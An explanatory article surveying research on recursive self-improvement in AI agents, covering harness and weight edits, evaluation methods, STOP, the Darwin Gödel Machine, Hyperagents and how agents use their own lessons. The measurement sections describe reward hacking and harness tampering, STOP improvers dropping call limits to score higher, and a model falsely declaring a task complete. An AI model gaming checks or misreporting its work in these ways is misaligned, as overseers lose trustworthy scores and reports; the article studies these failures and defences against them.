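# Recursive self-improvement and self-assimilation: testing whether AI agents can use the gains they make

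## What an AI agent is made of and which parts it can change

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself, including its ability to make further improvements. For most of its history, the idea was a subject of speculation and mathematics. Programmers now build *agents* by connecting language models to software that lets the models act, use tools and work through long tasks. These agents can rewrite their own instructions, notes and code, and in some experiments they also retrain their own models.

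Suppose such an agent spends a week fixing bugs for a software company. Each night it reviews the day's work and edits itself, and on Friday it reports that it is better at the job than it was on Monday. A higher score on Friday would not be enough to show that it is right. Friday's bugs may have been easier, or the difference may be luck. The edits may help only with bugs the agent had already seen, or the agent may have found a way to raise its score without improving the software.

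In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, launched a feature similar to the nightly edit, called "dreaming". Anthropic's documentation page, *Dreams*, describes a job that reads an agent's stored notes and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new set of notes, merging duplicates and replacing outdated entries. The job takes minutes to a few hours. Anthropic's launch announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests run by Harvey, a customer that uses the agents for legal work. The announcement gives neither the number of tasks nor the conditions of the comparison, so a reader cannot tell how much of the rise came from the rewritten notes.

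The subject goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later idea of a singularity to this passage. Good's machine starts out above human level, but an agent that edits its own notes doesn't have to, so researchers can already test a small part of the idea.

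### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model's *weights*, which are numbers set during training, determine how it responds. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) hold that a model is not an agent when it is called once but becomes one when it runs in a loop with tools and memory. The *harness* is everything around the model that makes the loop run.

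*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a coding agent that repairs bugs in software projects. The agent's harness is a folder of files, so its parts are easy to see. The *prompt* holds the instructions that the model reads with every task. The *memory* holds up to twelve lessons from earlier tasks, each at most 400 characters long. A *tool* is a function the model can call to do something outside itself, such as running a command on the computer. *Hooks* are short programs that run automatically before a call to the model or after a result comes back. At the start, the folder held only a short prompt and one tool for running commands, with no lessons or hooks.

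With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model and C++ as the programming language, this agent first solved 10% of its 20 practice tasks. It often repaired the bug correctly but scored zero because it had also added its own tests to the project's test files. These changes conflicted with the official tests that the scoring software tried to insert into the same files, so no tests ran. Such conflicts caused 16 of the 18 failures. The agent used the records of these failures to write a rule against modifying test files, which it put in both its prompt and its memory. Its practice score rose to 62.5%. In the next round, it added a hook that detects when the model seems about to submit its work and inserts a reminder if there is no sign of a test run. The score rose to 72.5%.

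Many harnesses also contain *skills*, which Yang and colleagues left out. A skill is a reusable procedure that the agent loads when a task requires it. For this agent, a skill might be the steps for building a C++ project and running one test out of hundreds. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can keep a skill almost anywhere, including in written instructions, in a tool or in its weights.

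A compact notation helps to keep track of which part has changed. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write version *k* of an agent as

$$A^{(k)} = (M^{(k)}, H^{(k)};\ E^{(k)})$$

where *M* is the model, *H* the harness and *E* the environment. The environment covers the tasks and the conditions under which the agent meets them, which for the coding agent include a limit of 80 steps and $1.50 per attempt. The semicolon separates the agent proper from its surroundings. Call Monday's agent version 1 and Friday's version 5. If nobody has retrained the model, *M* is the same in both, and any real gain must lie in *H*. If the bugs also got easier during the week, *E* has changed too, and the difference between the two scores no longer measures the agent.

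How much a change to *H* alone can help depends on how complete *H* already is. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, kept a model's weights fixed and changed how the harness shortened old material and reacted when work stalled. With a very small *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once, complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169 tasks. The effect mostly disappeared when Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, moved seven models between three finished harnesses. Apart from a few pairings, swapping the harness changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one. Both results make sense if most of the gain comes from supplying something the harness lacked. Yang and colleagues' agent began with almost everything missing, so its steep rise is poor evidence of how much a well-built agent could still gain overnight.

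### Correcting an answer and changing the agent

An agent can write a repair that does not compile, read the error message and fix the code without changing itself. It can then make the same mistake on a similar bug later. For Liu and colleagues, keeping the corrected file does not count as improving the agent unless the correction also alters something the agent will reuse, such as its harness or weights. Ren and colleagues make the same distinction in their formal definition. They divide an agent into a temporary state (the conversation so far, the current plan), which it typically discards when the task ends, and a lasting configuration of weights and harness. They count only changes to the configuration as self-improvement.

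Chen and colleagues rank changes to an agent by how long they last. Corrected answers rank lowest because they disappear when the task ends. Some systems adjust their weights while they work, and those adjustments last for a session. Changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely.

Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, has this structure. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each session starts with a fresh context window, and two things carry over from earlier sessions: instructions that the user writes and notes that Claude writes itself. The software loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of Claude's notes at the start of a session. A lesson on line 300 therefore stays in the agent's files but may have no effect on its work. Showing that a change persists is thus not enough to show *self-assimilation*, in which an agent keeps a gain, uses it in later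 work and does better as a result. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, sets a similar standard for comparing them, which is whether they prove that stored experience causes better behavior later. A lasting change is recursive only if it also affects the *improver*, the procedure that proposes, tests and selects the changes.

### Notes, code and weights compared

Edits to notes and instructions are cheap. Ten rounds of work on one skill cost about $6.40 in *SkillGrad* (2026). *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) puts one accepted change to a prompt at about $2, and a full campaign with its final evaluation at $50 to $100. Code should cost little more to write, since the model also produces it as text, but unlike a note, it can fail to run. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a quick check on every proposed edit so that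 a broken hook never reached the agent.

Training costs more. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, improved a customer-service agent for a shop and an airline by letting it edit its own written rules and then training its model, a small one with 12 billion weights. One round took about 340 hours of processor time on AI chips and cost $260 to $360, including the rule editing. The costs compared here come from different tasks, so they support only an order-of-magnitude comparison.

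The more expensive changes are also more dependable. A note works only if the harness includes it in the model's context and the model then acts on it. When Zhang and colleagues had the model diagnose failed conversations, it classified 44% of them as cases where the agent had read clear guidance and not followed it. Code avoids part of this problem because a hook runs whether or not the model would have followed the rule on its own. A lesson in the weights is present in every call. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a gradient from the weights through stored notes to the context window. Each step away from the weights makes a change easier to write and read but makes recall less stable.

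Readable memory makes it easier to tell when something was never recorded. *Route to Remember* (2026) found that facts trained into weights could persist after the original conversation had dropped out of the context window. But written memory did better on questions where the right answer was that the information had never been recorded, since a file can be searched for a missing record in a way that weights can't.

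Files are also easier to repair after a bad edit. Yang and colleagues note that a harness can be restored to an earlier version file by file, which is not guaranteed for changes to weights. An engineer can restore a saved copy of the old weights, but this discards everything learned since, whereas deleting one line from a memory file removes one lesson. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a single set of weights commonly serves millions of users, with no way to treat them differently. Zhang and colleagues eased both problems by training an *adapter*, a small add-on to the weights, and leaving the original model unchanged.

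They then tested the finished agent with only its new rules, with only its new weights, and with both. On airline tasks that the original agent had never solved, the rules alone reached 27% and the weights alone 5%. On airline tasks that it had always solved, the weights alone reached 99% and the rules alone 93%. The rules supplied facts, such as how many bags a passenger may check for free. The model could see these facts during training but did not absorb them. Without the rules, the retrained agent failed all 28 baggage-task conversations in which it had not opened the document containing the allowance. The comparison on never-solved tasks covers only 15 tasks, and 14 of them depend on facts that the researchers had made harder to find by splitting the airline's policy into separate documents. The pattern is plausible, but that setup probably accounts for part of the gap.

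*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) objects to treating notes as learning, since the same frozen model reads them every session. This is correct as a description, and it fits the results of Yang and colleagues, who found, among the kinds of failure they could detect, no repair that the original model was incapable of making. The objection matters less for the question about Friday, because the company employs the whole agent, which keeps whatever the files contribute as long as they stay with the model. It matters more if someone moves the model without its files, or if the files grow beyond what the model can usefully read.

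### Measuring a change

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them, such as Multi-SWE-Bench, the collection of bug repairs that Yang and colleagues used. *Held-out tasks* are tasks that played no part in choosing which changes to keep. Yang and colleagues set aside 50 for each programming language and ran them only at the end. This precaution is worthwhile because, in the forecasting experiments of *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution*, gains were two to three times as large on data used in the editing process as on unused data. An agent that judges its Friday version on Monday's bugs will probably overstate its progress for the same reason.

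A *sealed evaluator* is a test whose tasks, answers and scoring code the agent can neither read nor edit. *Evo-Bench* (2026) approximates one only in its final test, which begins after the harness is frozen and returns no evidence to the agent that edited the harness. During development, that agent may see expected answers. *Harmony Harness* (2026) addresses editing by copying the scoring files before every step and restoring them afterwards, so changes to them can't affect the next evaluation.

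These defenses exist because of *reward hacking*, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score stands for. For example, a coding agent might rewrite a failing test so that it always passes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) is concerned with agents that come across a weak scoring script or a revealing file while doing a task, without looking for one. Self-editing makes the consequences last longer. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that later versions inherit the modified harness, so a false gain can carry over and compound.

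A score can also mislead when nobody has cheated. On the held-out C++ tasks, the score of Yang and colleagues' agent rose from 12.9% to 87.1%. The official tests confirm the repairs, but the agent's repairs had often been right from the start, and much of the rise came from no longer conflicting with the scoring software. These figures therefore don't show that the agent became nearly seven times better at fixing bugs. A company that wants new tests along with its repairs might even consider the rule against touching test files a step backwards.

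## When self-improvement is recursive

Even if a fair test confirms that the company's agent was better on Friday than on Monday, the improvement may not have been recursive. People use "recursive" for three different claims, and each needs its own evidence. In *repeated improvement*, the same improver makes the agent better over several rounds. In *recursive improvement*, some of the changes are to the improver itself, and the changed improver carries out later rounds. In *accelerating improvement*, each round improves the agent more than the one before.

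If the agent follows the same review instructions in every nightly edit and its notes keep getting better, the improvement is repeated. If it also rewrites those instructions on Tuesday night and improves by following the new version on Wednesday night, the improvement is recursive. If Wednesday's edit adds six points to its score after Tuesday's added five, the improvement is accelerating, at least so far.

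Liu and colleagues describe a single round with an update rule:

$$X^{(k+1)} = I^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)};\ \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

*X* is whatever the round changes, which may be the harness, the model or even the improver. *I* is the improver, and Φ is the feedback it works from, such as test results and records of failures. In repeated improvement, *X* gets better while *I* stays the same. In recursive improvement, the system's own changes must turn one improver into another, and the new one must then produce the next *X*, so a better improver that is never used does not qualify. Accelerating improvement concerns the size of the step from one *X* to the next on an unchanged test, which the rule does not specify. Better feedback may also increase the gain without any change to *I*, for example if an engineer supplies more detailed failure records.

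Changing an improver can make it worse, so Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a survey centered on robotics. They consider recursion shown only when the changed process produces a better next improvement than a frozen copy of the old process would. Most of the work they review achieves some kind of self-improvement, but few systems make a recursive update. A system can meet this standard without accelerating, because the standard compares two improvers in the same round, whereas acceleration compares two rounds of the same run.

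### Why a better improver need not bring acceleration

A small model shows how. Let the first round gain *g* points, and let each later gain be *r* times the previous one. After *n* rounds the total gain is

$$G_n = g\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = g\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r} \qquad (r \neq 1)$$

With a first gain of 5 points and *r* = 0.6, the total approaches 5 / (1 − 0.6) = 12.5 points but never passes it. With *r* = 1, every round adds 5 points, and with *r* above 1, each round adds more than the one before.

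| Ratio *r* | Gains in rounds 1 to 5 | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5, 3, 1.8, 1.1, 0.6 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 25 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 5, 6, 7.2, 8.6, 10.4 | 37.2 | 933 |

The ratio *r* depends on how much the improver's skill grows each round and how much harder the remaining problems are. Suppose the easy repairs run out quickly, so that an unchanged improver gains only half as much each round as in the one before. Its ratio is 0.5, and its total gain approaches 10 points. Now suppose a second improver rewrites itself and becomes 20% more effective every round. Its ratio is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, and its total gain approaches 12.5 points. From the second round on, it gains more per round than the unchanged improver, so the improvement is recursive even by Dong and colleagues' standard. Yet each gain is smaller than the last. For its gains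 to grow, this improver would have to more than double its effectiveness every round. Liu and colleagues describe a pattern like this in MetaRSI, an AI research system whose revised improver gained more than the original, although gains shrank under both.

The model is harder to apply to real scores because most tests stop at 100%. The practice score of Yang and colleagues' C++ agent rose by 52.5 points in one round and by 10 in the next, a ratio of about 0.19. Only 37.5 points were left after the first gain, so the ratio could not have exceeded about 0.71 even with a perfect improver. A falling ratio near the top of a test is therefore weak evidence that an improver can no longer find useful changes. A rising ratio can also mislead. If an agent first makes a small improvement to a minor tool and then happens to fix a fault that had ruined most of its answers, its gains grow even though the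 improver has not changed.

### Three systems that edit their own improvers

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows recursion in its simplest form. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with an improver that was a short Python program. Its inputs are a piece of code, a function that scores such code, and access to a language model. The program asks the model for several better versions, scores each one and returns the best. STOP then gives the improver its own source code as the code to improve:

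$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\ I_{t-1},\ L)$$

*L* is the language model, and *û* scores an improver by running it on practice problems and averaging the results. The new improver replaces the old one and runs the next round.

The practice problem was to work out a hidden rule about strings of ten bits from examples, some of them wrongly labeled. With GPT-4, the average score on fresh problems rose over one to three rounds. The researchers then compared an improver that had been through four rounds with the original on five other kinds of problem, without editing it further. It did better on all five, by widely varying amounts. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT logic puzzles, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations. The results also depended on the underlying model, which the loop cannot change. With the weaker GPT-3.5, average performance fell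 as the rounds went on, and only 12% of 25 runs gained at least 3%.

STOP is recursive, since each improver writes its successor. The comparison with the original improver suggests that the change was an improvement, at least for solving puzzles. As Zelikman and colleagues point out, an improver that is better at such tasks need not be better at improving itself. They had written limits on the number of model calls into the first improver's editable code. Later versions often dropped these limits as a simplification, and programs that ignored them scored higher. The researchers so moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, which the improver receives but does not rewrite.

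The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the idea to a whole coding agent. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests. Each round has five steps:

1. The software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring.
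2. A model reads the parent's code and the records of its failures, and proposes one new feature. The prompt for this step is handwritten and never changes.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it passes this first check. The strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored below its parent.

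After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%. The run took about two weeks. The useful edits included a tool for viewing only part of a file and a routine that drafts several solutions and has a model choose the best. The gain did not come just from fitting SWE-bench's tasks, because the best agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a coding benchmark not used in its development, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

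Recursion, meaning changes to the improver itself, accounts for about 11 points of the 30-point rise. When the original agent did all the editing, the best score was 39%, so a fixed improver was enough for the other 19 points. Removing the archive reduced the score more, to 23%. On this evidence, the archive, which humans designed and the agents could not alter, mattered more than recursion. These shares are rough because the researchers report repeat runs only for the complete system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% on a 50-task subset, against 28% for the version with a fixed improver.

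In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a better agent is also better at improving agents only because rewriting an agent is a coding task. Getting better at reviewing scientific papers does not make an agent better at editing its own code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed this dependence by combining two agents in one editable program. The *task agent* does the work. The *meta agent* edits the program, including its own part, and decides what to change, which replaces the handwritten prompt for proposing features. It starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code, and is also given the location of past results and the number of rounds left. The archive works much as before.

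The researchers ran the system five times, for 100 rounds each, on two jobs at once and report median scores on held-out tasks. In the first job, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, the score rose from 0 to 0.710. In the second, the agent wrote reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's movement during training. It practiced on walking and was tested on making the robot raise its body as high as possible. The score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, and the successful agents almost always got the robot to jump. When the original meta agent made all the edits, the scores were 0 on paper acceptance and 0.213 on the robot task.

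The zeros exaggerate the contrast, because the first task agent scored 0 on papers for giving its answers in the wrong format. One later version that accepted 99% of papers got 49% right, so the meaningful rise is from roughly 0.5 to 0.710. On coding, the new system gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, so the extra freedom brought no clear advantage where the older design already worked.

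A further experiment provides better evidence of recursion. Over the rounds, the meta agents had built themselves a tracker for past scores and a memory of which edits had helped or gone too far. The researchers froze these evolved meta agents and had them build graders for mathematics olympiad solutions, which was a new task for them. The best graders' median gain within 50 rounds, which the researchers call improvement@50, was 0.630 with the evolved meta agents and 0 with the original one. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave 0.620, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. The gain therefore came mostly from transferring skill at improving agents.

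The advantage did not last, however. When the systems could edit themselves for 200 rounds, those that started with an evolved agent reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The inherited improver gave a head start, but there was little sign that it raised the score the systems could eventually reach. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also found that progress leveled off within a few hundred rounds, and do not claim that it accelerated.

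| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver's code, including its prompts and search method | The language model, the scoring function, the practice problems, the limits on calls and the number of rounds |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's code, including its prompts, tools and way of working | The language model, the benchmark and its scoring, the archive, the choice of parents and the prompt that proposes features |
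| Hyperagents | The code of the task agent and the meta agent, including prompts, tools and memory | The language model, the tasks and their scoring, the number of rounds, the archive and the choice of parents |

In a side experiment, Hyperagents could also edit the rule for choosing parents. The average score was 0.491, between 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the handwritten rule, though none of the differences was statistically significant. All three systems are recursive within their limits, and none has shown acceleration. In another survey called *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly find that systems have, in limited settings, improved how they produce later updates, but that no study establishes reliable acceleration.

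### Notes, successors and laboratories

The definitions are harder to apply when the improver is not a separate piece of code. If an agent only adds notes, whether its improvement is recursive depends on what the notes are about and when the agent reads them. A note that a C++ project's test files are off limits affects only the agent's work on bugs. But if the agent notes that last night's edit overcorrected and reads this before tonight's edit, the note affects the improver, so the agent can improve recursively without changing its own code. Some of the memory entries in Hyperagents are of this kind. One records that a change had made the paper reviewer far too lenient, and the agent used this entry in the next round to set stricter criteria.

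An agent that trains a separate successor is closer to what Good had in mind. If the successor only answers customers' questions while the old agent trains the next one, *X* has improved and *I* has not. The process becomes recursive when the successor takes over the training. AIDE², a system that rewrites a research agent, is not recursive in its main run, because the program doing the rewriting never changes. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, would exclude some successors for another reason. They reserve their term for gains that reach a system while it is in use, and they class a gain that arrives only through later, separate training as a different process. That distinction makes sense for judging a deployed product but matters less for recursion, since a chain of successors can improve its improver even if no member of the chain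 ever changes.

In the third case, a laboratory's staff use its model to build the next one. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts Anthropic's announcement in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. It also recounts a November estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that a year of Anthropic's recent progress on benchmarks would have taken two years at the earlier pace. METR attributed 80% of the speedup to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic had commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

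Here *X* is the model and *I* is the whole laboratory (its staff, computers and current model). Each new model changes *I*, so the laboratory improves recursively if the new model makes it better at building the next one. The model by itself does not improve recursively, because people still choose what to build and decide whether it is good enough. METR's estimate is some evidence that models do help build their successors. It is weaker evidence of acceleration in the sense of the ratio model, which measures progress per round rather than per year. A laboratory that finished its rounds in half the time would double its yearly progress even if every round brought the same gain.

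### The dispute over the "self"

As the laboratory case shows, whether self-improvement counts as recursive depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Zelikman and colleagues drew it around everything that matters to performance, and so concluded that STOP is "not full recursive self-improvement", because the language model never changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents also fall short by that standard. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues reply in effect that every real system has some fixed boundary, if only its hardware and its objective, and that progress means moving the boundary outward. Their view is easier to work with, since a standard that allows nothing to stay fixed would exclude every system that anyone could build. But if any boundary will do, "self-improvement" means little unless the speaker specifies which parts can change.

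Salvaggio's November 2026 article asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. He argues that every self-improvement loop relies on a signal that stands in for human judgment, and that something outside the loop has to supply it. Current agents are also many copies of the same trained model. He expects them to converge on the same ideas without varied input, like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker until only noise is left. His main evidence is a summer 2026 study in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could set up experiments, but they made poor use of feedback and kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed.

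The experiments with Hyperagents support part of Salvaggio's objection. The signal for judging papers came from past decisions by human reviewers. Variety also mattered. Without the archive, which preserves different lines of descent, median scores fell to 0 on papers and 0.116 on robots. But the archive is simple software, and it kept copies of one frozen model productive for many rounds. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to a loop that needs nothing from outside than to recursion in a narrow field with a dependable score. The summer study concerns the harder case of open-ended research, but newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, so its result may already be out of date.

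The online forum discussion *Sparks of RSI?* raises a different objection. Its opening post claims that long-running agents already show the first sparks of recursive self-improvement, but one participant replies that bounded improvement should not count. The participant reserves the term for a process that eventually goes far beyond present civilization, and argues that most of what agents do to themselves after release will never lead there. For example, notes and better harnesses do not enable a language model to play good chess. Training with automatically checked rewards can instill such skills, so the participant thinks the most likely near-term route is to automate the routine research that applies this training. If so, automated research in laboratories would matter much more to recursive self-improvement than agents editing their own harnesses.

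The opening post's author replies that a spark is not a wildfire, but the time to prepare for a wildfire is before it arrives. The participant accepts this but answers that most sparks never start one. The two now agree on much of what current agents can do, but they still disagree about which sparks matter and whether the term should name a mechanism or an outcome.

Reserving the term "recursive self-improvement" for the outcome, growth without limit, avoids applying a frightening phrase to a file of notes. But then no experiment of finite length could ever show it, because any run that has ended might have leveled off the next day. In the ratio model, systems with *r* = 0.6 and *r* = 1.2 can both have an improver that rewrites itself, but only the second grows without limit. Using the term for the mechanism lets researchers establish that an improver has changed and then measure *r*. The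 forum's real disagreement is over which of these loops could ever sustain a ratio above 1, and researchers can test that by experiment.

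## Self-assimilation: when an agent uses the gains it has made

A loop of self-improvement can keep going only if later rounds use what earlier rounds found. An agent may fail at this even when everything it found is correct. It may write a good lesson in a file and never open the file again, or open it and ignore the lesson.

Researchers have not settled on a definition of self-assimilation. The one used here compares an agent that has its kept changes with a copy of the same agent that lacks them. Both attempt the same later tasks under the same conditions:

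$$\text{assimilated gain} = S(\text{with the changes}) - S(\text{without the changes})$$

*S* is the score. Suppose the company's coding agent fixed 50% of Monday's bugs and 62% of Friday's, and a copy without the week's edits fixed 58% of Friday's. The agent has assimilated a gain of 4 points. The other 8 points of the increase came from something else, such as easier bugs. A negative result means the agent would do better without its own edits.

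The comparison works for any change to the harness or the weights that an engineer can undo. A change to the improver needs a different score, because it may not help the agent fix today's bugs but still lead to a better edit tonight. Other researchers make similar comparisons under other names. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), for example, tests several ways of carrying experience from one episode to the next against a baseline that discards the dialogue after each episode.

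### From a discovery to a better score

A discovery has to survive seven steps before it raises later scores. The rule that Yang and colleagues' C++ agent wrote against modifying test files shows what each step involves:

1. The agent *finds* the gain. It works out from its records that conflicts over test files cause most of its zeros.
2. The improver *accepts* the rule, and ideally rejects worse ones.
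3. The harness *stores* the rule somewhere that outlasts the session.
4. The agent *calls up* the rule when it applies. A lesson on line 300 of Claude Code's notes can fail here.
5. The model *follows* the rule until the task is finished.
6. The benefit is *worth its cost*. Reading the rule takes time and space in the context window, and a needless rule can distract the model from a necessary one.
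7. The rule is *still useful later*. It would stop being so if the company began asking for new tests.

A little arithmetic shows how much the middle of this chain matters. Suppose a skill adds *g* points on tasks where the agent loads and follows it, and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is

$$\text{gain} = p_{\text{load}} \times p_{\text{follow}} \times g - c$$

where *c* is the cost of having the skill around, also in points. Let *g* be 20 and ignore the cost. An agent that loads the skill 25% of the time, and then follows it 60% of the time, gains 0.25 × 0.60 × 20 = 3 points. An agent that loads it 96% of the time and follows it 90% of the time gains about 17. Making the skill twice as good would bring the first agent only 3 more points, whereas raising its loading rate to 96% would bring it 8.5 more.

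The loading rates in this example are close to those Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured for a weak and a strong model in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*. The rates of following, 60% and 90%, are only illustrative. The measured rates were lower, at 14.2% for Qwen3-32B, a small open model from Alibaba, and 75.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With the measured rates, the same skill would add 0.7 points for Qwen3-32B and 14.5 for Claude Opus 4.6.

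### Writing updates and benefiting from them

A before-and-after score combines two abilities, writing a useful change and using it. Lin and colleagues separated them by having one model write the updates and another do the tasks. The task model attempted a batch of tasks, the writer read the records and edited the harness, and the task model began the next batch with the edited version. The writer could edit skills, and on one benchmark also prompts and memory. The software scored each task before the writer saw any record of it, so an update could not raise the score on a task it was based on.

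Let Δ(*f*, *e*) be the gain of a task-solving model *f* when model *e* writes its updates. The two measures are

$$\Delta_{\text{update}}(e) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{f} \Delta(f,e), \qquad \Delta_{\text{benefit}}(f) = \max_{e}\ \Delta(f,e)$$

The first rates a writer by the average gain of three task-solving models. The second rates a task-solving model by its largest gain with any of three writers. Taking the largest of three noisy results somewhat overstates the benefit.

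Seven models served as writers, and six of them also solved tasks from three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs from SWE-bench; MCP-Atlas, a set of 500 requests that each require several calls to outside tools; and SkillsBench, a set of 86 tasks from 11 fields.

The writers differed little. The best and worst were at most 3.1 points apart on each benchmark, and no writer was best on all three. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, was the best writer on SkillsBench, with an average gain of 3.8 points compared with 2.3 for Opus 4.6. On one SkillsBench task that involved counting events in a data stream, Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 without a skill because it did not filter out one type of event. It scored 1.0 with a skill written by either model, and both skills gave the same five steps.

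Lin and colleagues conclude that developers should spend their money on the model that does the tasks, since a cheap model can write the updates. The evidence for this is good on SWE-bench Verified, where average gains ranged from 5.9 to 8.2 points depending on which model wrote the updates. It is weaker on MCP-Atlas, where average gains ranged from 0.6 to 3.6 points. That 3-point spread is small compared with the differences between task-solving models, but it is large relative to the gains on MCP-Atlas, the smallest of which was close to zero.

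The benefits varied much more. The table gives each model's gain in points and the score it started from:

| Task-solving model | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +4.4 from 3.6% | +1.0 from 3.6% | +5.8 from 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | +19.3 from 20.7% | +4.3 from 25.0% | +1.1 from 4.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +15.8 from 26.2% | +7.0 from 28.0% | +7.0 from 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.4 from 66.0% | +3.6 from 42.4% | +15.1 from 5.8% |
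| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.8 from 73.2% | +3.2 from 54.0% | +3.5 from 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.6 from 74.2% | +3.6 from 61.0% | +5.8 from 25.6% |

On SWE-bench Verified and MCP-Atlas, models of middling strength gained the most. Lin and colleagues attribute the strongest models' small gains to a ceiling, since a model that already solves most tasks has less left to gain. Dividing each gain by the points the model had left is one way to check this. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6 gained 2.6 of the 25.8 points it had left (10%), while Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 of 79.3 (24%), so the ceiling explains much of the difference between their gains, but not all of it. On MCP-Atlas it could explain nearly all of the difference between Opus 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B, which gained about 9% and 10% of the points they had left.

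Limited room for improvement can't explain the results on SkillsBench, where Opus 4.6 started at only 25.6% and gained 5.8 points, while Haiku 4.5 gained 15.1. Perhaps the skills mostly contained information Opus 4.6 already had, or perhaps written advice could not fix its remaining failures. Either explanation would fit the earlier finding that harness changes help most when they supply something missing.

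The weakest model had the most room to improve, so its small gains need another explanation. Lin and colleagues found two problems in the SkillsBench records. The first was a failure to load skills, which Qwen3-32B did in 25.1% of its runs, compared with 95.7% for Opus 4.6. In one run, Qwen3-32B named the right skill but put the request to load it inside a longer message with its analysis and plan. The software accepted such requests only on their own, so the skill never reached the model's context.

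The second was failure to follow a skill after loading it. One skill for turning an essay into an audiobook listed several speech programs to try in turn. Qwen3-32B loaded it, hit a missing file at the first step, never tried the alternatives and declared the task complete. Its adherence also fell during a run, from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end on a scale from 0 to 1, while that of Opus 4.6 went from 0.89 to 0.80. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made these judgments without being told which model it was judging.

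Loading a skill and following it are separate problems. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Opus 4.6 but followed them in only 35% of the runs where it loaded them.

These failures are real, but they explain the scores less well than Lin and colleagues suggest. Qwen3-32B gained the least only on MCP-Atlas. On SWE-bench Verified it gained more than any of the Claude models, and on SkillsBench, where the failures were measured, it gained as much as Opus 4.6. The records also do not match the scores. Opus 4.6 loaded a skill in nearly all its runs and passed 17.7% of those, so it can't have passed more than about 21% overall. Yet its reported scores with updates were between 27% and 31%. The two sets of figures must come from different runs or different scoring, so the rates are better evidence of which steps fail than of how much each failure lowers the score.

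In most of these pairings, one model used another's lessons, so the cases closest to self-assimilation are those in which a model wrote its own updates. With its own updates, Opus 4.6 gained 2.2, 3.4 and 4.6 points on the three benchmarks. Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, where its own updates helped it more than any other model's did, and 1.1 on SkillsBench, but lost 0.7 on MCP-Atlas. A model can therefore assimilate its own lessons well in one kind of work and not at all in another.

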